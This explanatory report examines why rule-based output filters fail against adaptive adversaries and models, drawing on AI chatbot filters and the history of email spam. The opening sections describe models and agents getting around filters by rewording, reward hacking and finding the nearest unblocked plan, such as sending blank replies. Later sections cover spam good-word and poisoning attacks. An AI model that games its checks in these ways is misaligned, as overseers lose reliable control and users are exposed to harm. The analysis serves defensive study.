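# Limits of Rule-Based Output Filters Against Adaptive Models and Adversaries

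## What an output filter is and what it can promise

An output filter sits between the source of a text or action and its recipient, and can pass, block or change the output. Examples include a mail server's scan of incoming messages, a company's screening of its chatbot's replies, and a separate program that vets each command an AI agent proposes before it runs. Filters for language models often combine several methods. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems that use rule-based filters, classifiers and dedicated moderation models together, all applied after the model has written its response.

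Some of these checks are fixed rules, which are written in advance and give the same verdict on the same input every time, such as "block any reply that contains this account number". Much of their appeal is that outsiders can read and rerun them. But a fixed rule stays the same while the outputs it checks may change, and those outputs may come to satisfy the rule's wording while still doing what its author meant to stop. The change can come from an adaptive adversary, a person who alters tactics after learning how the filter behaves. Even without an adversary, it can come from an adaptive model, one whose output shifts through sampling, training or planning to whatever the filter permits.

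### One reply, three checks

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant built on a language model, and a customer asks why a transfer failed. The model drafts a reply saying that the transfer from account 20417733 failed because the recipient's name did not match, and that a member of staff may ring to confirm the details. The draft also includes a link to the help page. It goes through the bank's filter before the customer sees it.

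A blocklist stops the items on it and passes the rest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a documented list of elements that an organisation blocks as a matter of policy. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a filter of this kind. According to its *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can enter up to 10,000 words or phrases of at most three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches. Such a filter stops the draft if the bank has listed the account number, but lets it continue if the list holds only swear words and the names of rival banks.

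An allowlist passes only the items on it and stops the rest. NIST's older glossary entry *whitelist* refers to entities that are known to be benign and approved for use. In the bank's draft, an allowlist suits the link, because the bank can permit only the addresses of its own help pages. It suits the sentences badly, because nobody can list in advance every good answer to every customer. An allowlist for the text would mean having the model choose among prepared replies instead of writing freely. An omission from an allowlist stops something harmless, and somebody usually complains, so it is easier to notice than an omission from a blocklist, which lets harm through.

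The third check is a trained classifier, a filter whose verdict comes from a model fitted to labelled examples. Microsoft runs such classifiers on both the prompts and the replies of its Azure OpenAI service. They grade text as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the service blocks anything graded medium or above by default. The bank's draft would presumably be graded safe in all four categories. The cut-off at medium is a fixed rule, but the grade comes from fitted numbers, and no outsider can work it out by hand from a written criterion. A classifier may therefore be perfectly repeatable and still score poorly on auditability, which is how far an outsider can establish what a filter does, why it gave a verdict and whether it has changed.

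Product terminology doesn't always follow these distinctions. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for AI agents, has an "output allowlist" and an "output blocklist". Their entries describe kinds of behaviour, such as unsafe responses or claims to abilities the agent lacks, and a language model judges whether a reply matches them. In this report's terms, that is a trained classifier.

All of this holds only if the filter checks the output before the customer reads it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warns that if the service's filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes with the text unfiltered, and the developer has to look for an error note to find out. When the service streams a reply piece by piece, it stops once the filter detects a problem, but the customer may already have read the earlier pieces.

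### Misses and false blocks

A filter can pass harmful output (a miss) or block harmless output (a false block). Suppose the bank's assistant writes 10,000 replies in a week, and 100 of them would help someone commit fraud. The bank tries three versions of a word rule, each of which blocks everything the previous one did and more. The counts are invented.

| Rule: block a reply that contains… | Harmful, blocked | Misses | False blocks | Harmless, passed |
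|---|---|---|---|---|
| any of 20 exact phrases | 40 | 60 | 10 | 9,890 |
| any of 200 exact phrases | 70 | 30 | 150 | 9,750 |
| any key word from those 200 phrases | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9,000 |

Going from the first rule to the second prevents 30 misses but adds 140 false blocks, or about five for each miss prevented. Going from the second to the third prevents only 20 more misses and adds 750 false blocks, or nearly 38 for each. Harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so although the third rule blocks only 9% of harmless replies, they make up ten of every eleven replies it blocks.

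If a stricter rule blocks everything a looser one does and more, misses can only fall or stay level, and false blocks can only rise or stay level. Amazon's classifier has a strength setting that works this way. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "low" blocks only text that the classifier marks as harmful with high confidence, "medium" adds the medium-confidence cases, and "high" adds the low-confidence ones too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted output. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a filter that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive. A guard with both properties is "exact", which is what people usually have in mind when they ask for a filter that works.

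A better rule, unlike a stricter one, can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. NIST's glossary entry for *blacklist* describes a list of unacceptable words paired with a "clean word list", so that a ban on "secret" does not catch "secretary". (The entry calls this mistake a false negative, but by the usual convention it is a false positive, or false block.) The clean list prevents that mistake without letting any more secrets through.

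False blocks can also harm people, which a table that counts each one as a single unit doesn't show. One of the bank's 900 false blocks might have stopped a reply telling a worried customer never to read a one-time code to a caller, because the reply contained "one-time code". Amer and colleagues note more generally that withholding permitted information can keep people from recognising a danger or finding a remedy.

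### Form and meaning

A word rule about fraud makes many mistakes, but a word rule about an account number need not make any, because "contains this account number" is a property of form, which can be decided from the characters alone. A program reads the reply from left to right, compares it with the listed string and gives an answer in no more steps than the reply's length. Amer and colleagues note that an exact guard exists for any finite list of banned phrases. Properties of form also include properties of recorded actions, such as "this command sends money", provided the record is complete.

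"Helps someone commit fraud" is a property of meaning. It depends on what the output conveys or would bring about, and so on who reads it and what they already know. For example, the last clause of the bank's draft says that a member of staff may ring to confirm the details. This is a courtesy to the customer, but an impostor who has got into the customer's account could use it as a script for the next phone call. The characters are identical in both cases, so a rule based only on characters must classify both the same way and get one of them wrong. More context would help, though for some properties of meaning there are proofs that no filter can be right in every case.

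People who want to stop fraud write a rule about the form of a reply and hope that it tracks the meaning. The rule can guarantee that no reply it passes contains the listed string, but those replies may still convey the same information in another form.

### Four ways round a rule

The bank's choice of rule often changes which harmful replies turn up, but the table was based on the unstated assumption that the same 100 turn up under every rule. The rule can change them in four ways.

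A familiar way for an adversary to get past a filter is to reword. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, observes that incomplete lists of forbidden inputs tend to cover only the best-known bad inputs, and that attackers may find others the developer did not expect. The same goes for lists of forbidden outputs when a user can steer what the model writes. Classifiers are vulnerable too, since people can tune their prompts against the detector in use. A low average error rate is little assurance here, because an adversary does not pick outputs at random. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*, however small the average error, where *α* is the share of uses that come from an adversary, *σ* is the chance that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* is the least such an output costs.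 If one use in a thousand is hostile, the adversary succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least £10,000, the expected loss is at least £5 per use.

Rewording can also happen without anyone intending it. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and drawing one. Some filters intervene here by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. The remaining probabilities must still add up to one. *(G)I-DLE* (2025) shows that each permitted token's probability *P* therefore becomes *P*/*Z*, where *Z* is the total probability of all the permitted tokens. If the model had put nearly all the probability on a forbidden token, *Z* is tiny and the probability of each permitted token is multiplied by a large factor.

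*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example from programming. A programmer wants the rank of a matrix, but the model's most likely function name, `matrix_rank`, at 57.44%, no longer exists in the current version of the software library. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is second at 19.21%. Another function, `matrix_power`, exists but computes something else, and has a probability of only 0.20%. Banning the first name does not promote the second, because the filter works token by token and allows `matrix`, which begins other valid names. Once the model has written `matrix_`, the filter forbids `rank`, which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. *Z* is now at most 0.41%, so the probability of every remaining option grows at least 240-fold, and `matrix_power` becomes the most likely output at 57.70%, even though it does the wrong job. *AdapTrack*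 proposes letting the process back up and choose a different beginning. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee of such masking as one about "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

Training makes the shift last. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If passing the filter raises the score, the adjustment favours whatever passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which is what the developers want, from the proxy reward, which is what they can measure, and defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward. Suppose the bank gives every reply that passes its filter a proxy reward of +1, but a reply that helps a fraudster has a true reward of −1. A harmful reply that passes then has a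 gap of −2, and training reinforces it as strongly as an honest reply that passes. This is reward hacking, in which the measured score improves while the intended outcome gets worse. It requires no malice, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes in explaining how unmeasured qualities are neglected. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extends the concern from scoring programs to laws and institutional rules, which a trained model might also obey in form while defeating their purpose.

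Finally, a planning agent can take another route to its goal. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on an AI alignment wiki, describes a system that ranks some plan *X* highest until its designers add a penalty that covers *X*. The top-ranked plan is then likely to be *X′*, the plan most like *X* that escapes the penalty, because whatever made *X* score well probably makes similar plans score well too. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that *X′* may be just as dangerous as *X*. For example, if the bank's agent has the task of closing complaints quickly, and a rule forbids it to close any complaint without a reply, it could send blank replies.

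According to Arbital, the argument applies only when the system is searching for ways to reach a goal and the space of options is too rich for anyone to check all the neighbouring ones. The second condition fails in noughts and crosses, where one can ban the centre square and verify that no other square serves the same purpose. The article therefore favours agents that stay within approved kinds of plan over agents that may do anything outside a list of prohibitions. A commenter on the page objects that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise a goal subject to ad hoc penalties, because the design is so plainly doomed. Perhaps nobody would do so on purpose, but an agent with a task and a list of forbidden commands has roughly that design.

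### Where the harm goes

A displaced failure occurs when a rule moves harm to another form, channel or victim without preventing it. Criminology has a similar concept, called displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* explains that offenders may respond to a crackdown by changing the time, place, target, method or type of crime. Displacement can be partial, and it can even leave people better off. In the guide's example, 100 fewer crimes in one area and 50 more in the next still make a net reduction of 50. Displacement is called malign when it makes matters worse, for instance by shifting crime onto more vulnerable people.

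Displacement is also not inevitable. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, offenders move only when the reward justifies the new risk and effort, and a casual shoplifter will not cross town because the local shop has improved its security. It is doubtful how much this applies to text, since a language model can produce another wording in a fraction of a second. The guide also acknowledges that displacement sometimes goes undetected because it occurs where nobody collects data. This is a serious problem for filters, whose logs record only what they stopped.

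This is why a count of blocked outputs is poor evidence of safety. Buyers and regulators want assurance, a justified claim that a stated property holds even when someone is trying to break it. The definitions NIST collects under *security assurance* include both grounds for justified confidence in a claim and enough resistance to deliberate bypass. The stated property matters as much as the confidence, because the bank can have complete assurance that no filtered reply contains 20417733 without having any that its assistant is useless to fraudsters.

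Three questions, then, apply to any fixed rule, whether it guards an inbox or an AI agent:

1. What exactly does the rule guarantee?
2. What does it cost to step outside it?
3. Where do the failures go?

The bank's account-number rule guarantees that one string is absent from the replies it checks. Rephrasing the reply is enough to get around it. The rule doesn't cover other ways of conveying the number, channels without the filter, or customers whose numbers nobody put on the list.

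Email spam is a good place to try the questions on a larger scale. Like a chatbot's filter, a spam filter sits between a producer and a reader, and it faces senders who have money at stake and can test what gets through. Decades of records cover both the rules and the messages that senders wrote in response, whereas filters on AI output have existed for only a few years and much of their history is in company logs. The comparison is limited because, for most of those decades, a person had to think of the next wording, while a language model produces one whenever somebody asks it to try again.

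## Email spam: word rules, statistical filters and the spammers' replies

Most early spam filters were lists of words and patterns written by hand, and these were still the usual kind in 2000 (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias et al., *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, 2000). Even a simple rule can catch most spam. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reports that the single word "click" would catch 79.7% of the spam in his collection while blocking only 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But after spending about six months on such rules, he found the last few per cent of spam very hard to recognise, and each tightening blocked more legitimate messages. Graham reckoned that for most users, losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. The loss is also easy to overlook, because people stop checking the spam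 folder once the filter is good.

### Adding up scores

SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, doesn't usually let one word decide. Each of its rules tests for one feature of a message and carries a score. The program adds the scores of all the rules that match and declares the message spam if the sum reaches a threshold, by default 5.0. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a page of the project's documentation, gives the example of a spam that got through on a server whose operator had raised the threshold to 9.0 to protect honest mail. Six rules matched. (HTML is the code that formats web pages and many emails.)

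| Feature that the rule detects | Score |
|---|---|
| Run of exclamation marks in the subject | 0.650 |
| Message in HTML only, with no plain-text version | 0.320 |
| Some HTML in the message | 0.100 |
| Font colour of an unknown kind | 0.100 |
| Font colour outside the standard set | 0.100 |
| Learned word filter undecided | 0.001 |
| **Sum** | **1.271** |

The documentation suggests checking how often the exclamation-mark rule matches at the operator's own site. If it matches 300 spams and only 3 legitimate messages, the operator might double its score. That would bring the sum to 1.921, still far below 9.0. Scores also have to suit the recipient. A hospital needs low scores on rules about drugs, and a mortgage broker on rules about debt.

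Apache SpamAssassin writes the names of the matching rules into the message's header, so an auditor can look up their scores and check the total. The scores are harder to justify, because SpamAssassin fits them with a perceptron, a simple learning algorithm, to keep misses and false blocks low on a large body of mail. For example, the rule for messages that the learned word filter rates around 80% likely to be spam may carry a higher score than the rule for those it rates at 99%.

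### Misspellings, hidden code and pictures

One SpamAssassin rule matches four misspellings of "Viagra". It was presumably a response to spammers who had used those four, and it does not catch other misspellings.

HTML gave spammers another way to hide a word, because the code of a message can differ from what appears on the screen. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) tracked two such tricks at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced ordinary letters with numeric codes, and 7% split telltale words with invisible tags or comments. In both cases the recipient saw an ordinary "free", but the filter missed the word because full HTML processing of every message would have taken too much computing time. The letter codes were easy to detect, since legitimate mail hardly ever encodes an ordinary letter.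 Spammers dropped them soon after filters began checking for them, and their share fell to 0% by 2004. Splitting can take many forms, some of them hard to detect, and its share rose to 15%. If no message used both tricks, the share of spam using either one rose from 12% to 15% even though spammers had stopped using letter codes.

Other spammers moved the sales pitch into a picture and surrounded it with random, innocent text. Kaspersky, a security company, called graphical spam the defining feature of 2006. According to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, spammers at first only linked to pictures on the web, which saved bandwidth because most recipients never open the message. Mail providers blocked most linked pictures, so spammers put the pictures inside the messages. Providers then searched for identical pictures across millions of messages, and spammers varied each copy at random. Software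 that reads text in pictures was too slow for mail servers at the time. The rule against linked pictures made spammers use bandwidth to send pictures even in messages that nobody opened, but it did not stop the sales pitch.

### Which tricks died out

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb ran SpamAssassin over a large archive of spam and plotted the monthly share of messages that matched each of 495 tests. They called a technique extinct if its share fell to zero or nearly zero, and co-existing if its share persisted to the end of the period. They classed the rest, which fluctuated or mixed these patterns, as complex. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), report the counts as 236 extinct (48%), 64 co-existing (13%) and 195 complex (39%). They repeated the analysis on 169,274 spам messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of tests as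 extinct and 31% as co-existing.

The claim that about half the tricks died out probably overstates the filters' success. Pu and Webb did not publish how they sorted the curves into groups, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own method. Their method classes a test as extinct if its matches stopped, but also if it hardly ever matched at all.

A comparison of each trick's share before and after a rule against it appeared is more informative. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spams from 1998 to 2010. Some of their results:

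| What the rule detects | Year of the release | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending machine's greeting is four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Sending machine's greeting lacks a domain name | 2009 | 3% | 9% |

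The tricks that disappeared were easy to give up. A spammer can stop writing in capitals, or fix the program that forges the date, without losing sales. Five of the ten persistent tricks that Calais Guerra and colleagues list involve the greeting a mail server sends when it connects to another. Many spammers rented infected home computers, and the greeting probably depended more on those machines than on the message. A trick can also persist because the rule against it adds too few points to block a message.

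The timing doesn't always show that a rule caused a decline. HTML disguises began to decline at the end of 2003, months before SpamAssassin added rules against them in June 2004. Pu and Webb had attributed the decline to filtering, and Calais Guerra and colleagues regard the SpamAssassin rules as confirmation, but other filters, such as Hotmail's, may have started it.

Overall, each release did best on spam from about the time it came out or the year before, and then declined. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of 2006 spam, but for less than 30% of 2007 spam. Yet many spammers never adapted. Even the 2002 release often caught one group of spam, about 41% of all the messages, and later releases caught it more and more reliably. Another group, 11% of the messages, largely escaped all six. In 2010 some spam still matched more of the old rules than the new ones,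 so a filter that drops its old rules may let old tricks back in.

The study also shows that fixed rules can be audited. Researchers could run a 2002 filter on mail from 2010 because the project had kept every release. They had to turn off the rules that checked outside lists of bad senders, since not all past versions of those lists had survived.

### Word probabilities

Somebody has to notice a trick before writing a rule against it. A statistical filter avoids this by counting words in mail that people have already sorted. The standard method, naive Bayes, describes a message by features *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, each of which records whether a particular word is present. The odds that the message is spam are then:

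*P*(spam | *X*) / *P*(honest | *X*) = [*P*(spam) / *P*(honest)] × [*P*(*X*₁ | spam) / *P*(*X*₁ | honest)] × … × [*P*(*X*ₙ | spam) / *P*(*X*ₙ | honest)]

The first factor on the right is the overall ratio of spam to honest mail. Each of the others shows how much more often a feature occurs in spam than in honest mail. The method is called "naive" because the multiplication is correct only if words occur independently within each kind of mail, and they don't. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a naive Bayes filter also adds up scores and compares the total with a threshold. But its scores come from counts, and words typical of honest mail have negative scores.

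Graham used a variant. It started from about 4,000 spams and 4,000 honest messages and gave each word a spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99, counting every honest occurrence twice to guard against false blocks. For a new message it took the fifteen words whose probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₁₅ lay furthest from 0.5. Graham later wrote the combined probability as:

*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)]

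The filter blocked any message with a spam probability above 0.9. In Graham's mail, a message containing "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 0.99 probability. With no other evidence, a message containing both words would have a spam probability of (0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01), or 99.97%.

On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages. It also picked up signs of spam that nobody would have thought to write a rule for, such as "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, which indicated spam as strongly as any pornographic term. Misspellings now worked against the spammers, because a disguised word hardly ever occurs in legitimate mail. Once the filter has seen such a word a few times, it treats it as stronger evidence of spam than the plain word.

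The approach predates Graham's essay. In 2000, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* reported that two learned filters clearly outperformed the keyword filter in Microsoft's Outlook 2000. Graham told USENIX, a computing association, in an interview that earlier Bayesian filters hadn't worked very well, and that what was new in his essay was a way to make them work. Within months there were more than 30 statistical filters.

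### Adding good words

Because innocent words lower a message's spam score, a spammer can add them and leave the sales pitch unchanged. Suppose, with invented ratios, that a spam contains "unsubscribe", "offer" and "prices", which are 20, 10 and 5 times as common in spam as in honest mail. If spam and honest mail are equally common overall, the odds that the message is spam are 20 × 10 × 5, or 1,000 to 1. The filter blocks anything with a spam probability above 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the spammer adds three words that are each five times as common in honest mail, the odds fall to 8 to 1 and the message gets through. Graham gives three examples of words that are rare in spam.

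| Message | Odds of spam | Base-10 logarithm | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 to 1 | 3.00 | 99.9% | block |
| plus "though" | 200 to 1 | 2.30 | 99.5% | block |
| plus "tonight" | 40 to 1 | 1.60 | 97.6% | block |
| plus "apparently" | 8 to 1 | 0.90 | 88.9% | pass |

A spam from a web-hosting firm got through Graham's filter because it happened to mention several programming languages and the names Morris and Graham, all of which were common in his legitimate mail. Those words would have had no effect on most other people's filters. Graham's answer to deliberate attacks was therefore to train a filter on each user's own mail, so that a spammer writing to millions could not know which words would get past each person's filter. This defense doesn't apply to the many large services that used one filter for everybody.

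Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested how vulnerable such a shared filter was. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both to block 10% of legitimate messages, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors. At that setting, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

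"Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters" measured an attack by the number of added words needed to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their messages with them. Common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best lists contained words that occurred in a public archive of spam but were relatively far more frequent in ordinary English. An attacker could also send test messages and see which ones arrived.

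| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Feedback, any words that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Feedback, only the most helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures without feedback slightly overstate the attacker's success, because each comes from the word source that worked better against that filter. The 112 words for naive Bayes were chosen with the help of Reuters news articles, but the same source required 735 words against maximum entropy. The 149 words for maximum entropy came from internet discussion groups, which required 257 against naive Bayes. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use could easily have picked the wrong source.

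When attackers had feedback, the maximum-entropy filter was easier to beat than the naive Bayes filter, even though it was more accurate on ordinary mail. The word that most lowered a message's spam score had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum-entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes, on a scale where a total of −1 gets the median blocked spam through. Training a maximum-entropy filter with smaller weights meant that attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. Lowd and Meek note that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for a spammer who then gets 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

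Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. They disguised the spam in 5,000 test messages with good words, added these messages to the training data with extra weight, and tried the same attacks on another 5,000. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter had blocked 63% to 87% less spam when attacked, and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked within 1.4% of the amount they had blocked before any attack.

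The recovery is impressive, but the test favored the filter. The attacker kept using the old word list after the filter had learned it, and the researchers chose the extra weight that gave the best results on test data. They "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### The argument over random words

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, observed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that companies with Bayesian filters said padding didn't work, while companies selling other kinds of filter said it did. In Graham-Cumming's 2004 test, adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered spams delivered.

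Wittel and Wu found in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that adding words to spam could get it past one filter but not another. They took a short advertisement for anti-spyware software and made 1,000 padded versions for each number of added words. CRM114 caught every one. SpamBayes, which labels messages "spam", "honest" or "unsure", called 978 versions unsure and none honest when 100 random dictionary words were added. With 400 random words, it called 858 honest. Common English words were more effective, and adding 100 of them made it call 943 versions honest.

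Part of the disagreement is over what counts as getting through. Graham-Cumming says 50 common words are enough to beat SpamBayes, but with that many, SpamBayes classified 984 versions as unsure and none as legitimate. Whether an unsure message reaches the inbox depends on the user's settings. Graham-Cumming also reports the criticism that the test messages had hardly any header information, such as the route a message has taken, although most Bayesian filters rely heavily on it. That is a fair objection to the exact figures. Wittel and Wu call for a larger test than their own, which used variations on a single spam.

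Lowd and Meek found that adding random words to spam mostly fails, that adding words typical of honest mail can succeed, and that feedback on which messages get through makes the attack far stronger. Graham-Cumming concluded that the attacks are "real, but either impractical or defeatable", partly because a mail system can cut off feedback by not loading remote pictures and not reporting failed deliveries. This argument is persuasive for a private mail server but much less so for a public service, where, as Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman point out, a spammer can open an account and send test messages to it. Some techniques that worked well on Hotmail's old mail lost their effect within a week of deployment because spammers had adapted.

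### Defences, and an attack on retraining

*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) proposes a filter that keeps words typical of legitimate email from offsetting words typical of spam. The filter splits each email into segments, judges them separately, and classifies the email as spam if at least one segment is spam. In the worked example, if the sales pitch fell in one segment and the three added words in another, the pitch would still score 1,000 to 1 and the filter would block the email. This defence was more robust to added good words than the usual filters, which judge the message as a whole. It should work less well when the added words are mixed into the pitch, and each extra segment adds another chance of blocking a legitimate email. If each segment of a legitimate email had a 1% chance of looking like spam, independently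 of the others, a ten-segment email would have a nearly 10% chance of being blocked.

Another approach is to predict the spammer's reply. Dalvi and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), which treats filtering as a game between a classifier and an opponent. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) summarise the result as the classifier's best counter-strategy against an opponent who plays optimally. In the example, such a filter would calculate that three easily added words lower a message's odds of being spam from 1,000-to-1 to 8-to-1. It could then treat an 8-to-1 message containing those words as probable spam in disguise, though it might misclassify legitimate messages that look the same.

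In the model, the attacker knows the filter completely, makes the best possible change to each message, and doesn't know that the filter has adjusted. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic. Real spammers usually know less about the filter, but they can discover the adjustment from their next test messages, and then the filter has to recalculate. Calais Guerra and colleagues found a mixture of old and new tricks in every year, which also suggests many opponents of differing skill, whereas the simplest game has only one.

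Retraining avoids such assumptions by learning from whatever spammers send, but this also lets spammers influence the filter. Nelson and colleagues showed this with an attack on SpamBayes. The attacker sends messages full of everyday words, and the victim correctly labels them as spam. At the next retraining, those words become evidence of spam, and the filter starts blocking legitimate mail. When 101 of about 10,000 messages (1%) were attack messages, each containing 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The user may then switch the filter off, which lets in all the ordinary spam too.

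The 1% is a share of messages. The attack messages were so long that, going by the ratio Nelson and colleagues give for 2%, they must have contained about three times as many words as all the genuine mail. A limit on message length would presumably catch this version of the attack, although they say an attacker could adjust to such checks.

They also tried a narrower attack, in which a dishonest contractor wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed only 30% of the bid's words correctly, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the target emails, though there were only 20. This failure harms an honest sender, who may never learn that the message didn't arrive.

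One defence against poisoned training messages measures how the filter performs with and without each new message and discards those that make it worse. In a small trial, it identified every dictionary-attack message and discarded no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrower attack because the damage appears only when the target email arrives. Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to account for the poisoned scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then classified almost all spam as unsure.

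### What filtering achieved, and reworded spam

The filters largely succeeded for people who read email. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman put spam at about 10% of all mail in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007, but by then only a small fraction reached users, who mostly found it an annoyance. Each day, more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers labelled messages, which gave the service fresh training data, and newer learning methods could halve the spam that naive Bayes missed. In tests, filters with recent training data performed about as well on new spam as on old. Spammers may therefore have been rotating their tricks without getting any better overall. Graham had hoped that good filters would stop spam by making it unprofitable, but spammers kept sending it, and mail providers bore much of the cost.

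*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) cites a detection rate of 99.9% for Google. At that rate, a service that receives a billion spam messages a day, as Hotmail might have in 2007, would deliver a million of them. A detection rate also doesn't count legitimate messages blocked by mistake.

Language models let spammers easily reword a message to remove the evidence of spam, which added good words can only outweigh. If a model replaced "unsubscribe", "offer" and "prices" in the worked example with words equally common in both kinds of mail, the odds of spam would fall from 1,000 to 1 to even, without any padding. Graham had argued that a spammer who avoided every suspicious word would be left with a bland line and a link, which few people would follow. That argument is less reassuring when a model can write a persuasive pitch in ordinary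 language. Lowd and Meek anticipated part of this in 2005, when they warned that a language model could turn a suspicious list of good words into plausible sentences.

Earlier experiments suggest that changing words works better than disguising them, at least against older statistical filters. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes tests by Ozkan and colleagues in which splitting or obscuring words had limited effects, while adding or substituting words significantly reduced accuracy. But disguise can work against neural filters. In another experiment the paper describes, small changes to characters reduced one such filter's accuracy on one collection of spam from 99% to 40%.

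Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six neural filters on three public collections of email, using attacks that ranged from altered characters to whole paragraphs written by AI. They removed links and numbers from the messages before training, so the filters classified only plain text. Like Wittel and Wu's test, the experiment therefore gave the filters much less information than a working mail service has. Rewording a message changes neither the machine that sends it nor the site where the recipient is supposed to pay, which is one reason mail providers also authenticate senders and some campaigns against spam have tried to block the payments.

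## Email spam: rules on senders and payments

Mail providers set fixed rules for who may send a message, and card networks set them for who may collect payment for the products it advertises. Some of these rules kept working after spammers learned exactly what they test, because rewording a message is not enough to pass them.

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

An email carries two sender addresses. The sending machine gives the receiving server an envelope address, which servers use to return undeliverable mail, and the recipient sees a separate address in the "From" line. Email's original design lets anyone write anything in either. Three standards now restrict this, all using the Domain Name System (DNS), a public directory where domain owners can publish records about their domains.

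Suppose the bank with the chat assistant owns the domain bank.example and wants to stop fraudsters from writing to customers in its name.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) is an allowlist of machines. The bank publishes a DNS record that lists the machines allowed to send its mail and ends with an instruction to treat all others as unauthorised. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the record for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the connecting machine is on the list. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (Kitterman, 2014) defines a pass as a statement that the machine may send mail under that domain. SPF does not check the From line, which the customer sees, so a fraudster could pass with an envelope address at another domain and still put bank.example in the From line.

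With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the bank's mail server uses a private key to sign the body of each message and some of its headers, including the From line. The bank publishes the matching public key in DNS, and the receiving server uses it to verify the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. But DKIM doesn't require the signing domain to match the From address, so a fraudster could put a valid signature from another domain on a message with the bank's address in the From line.

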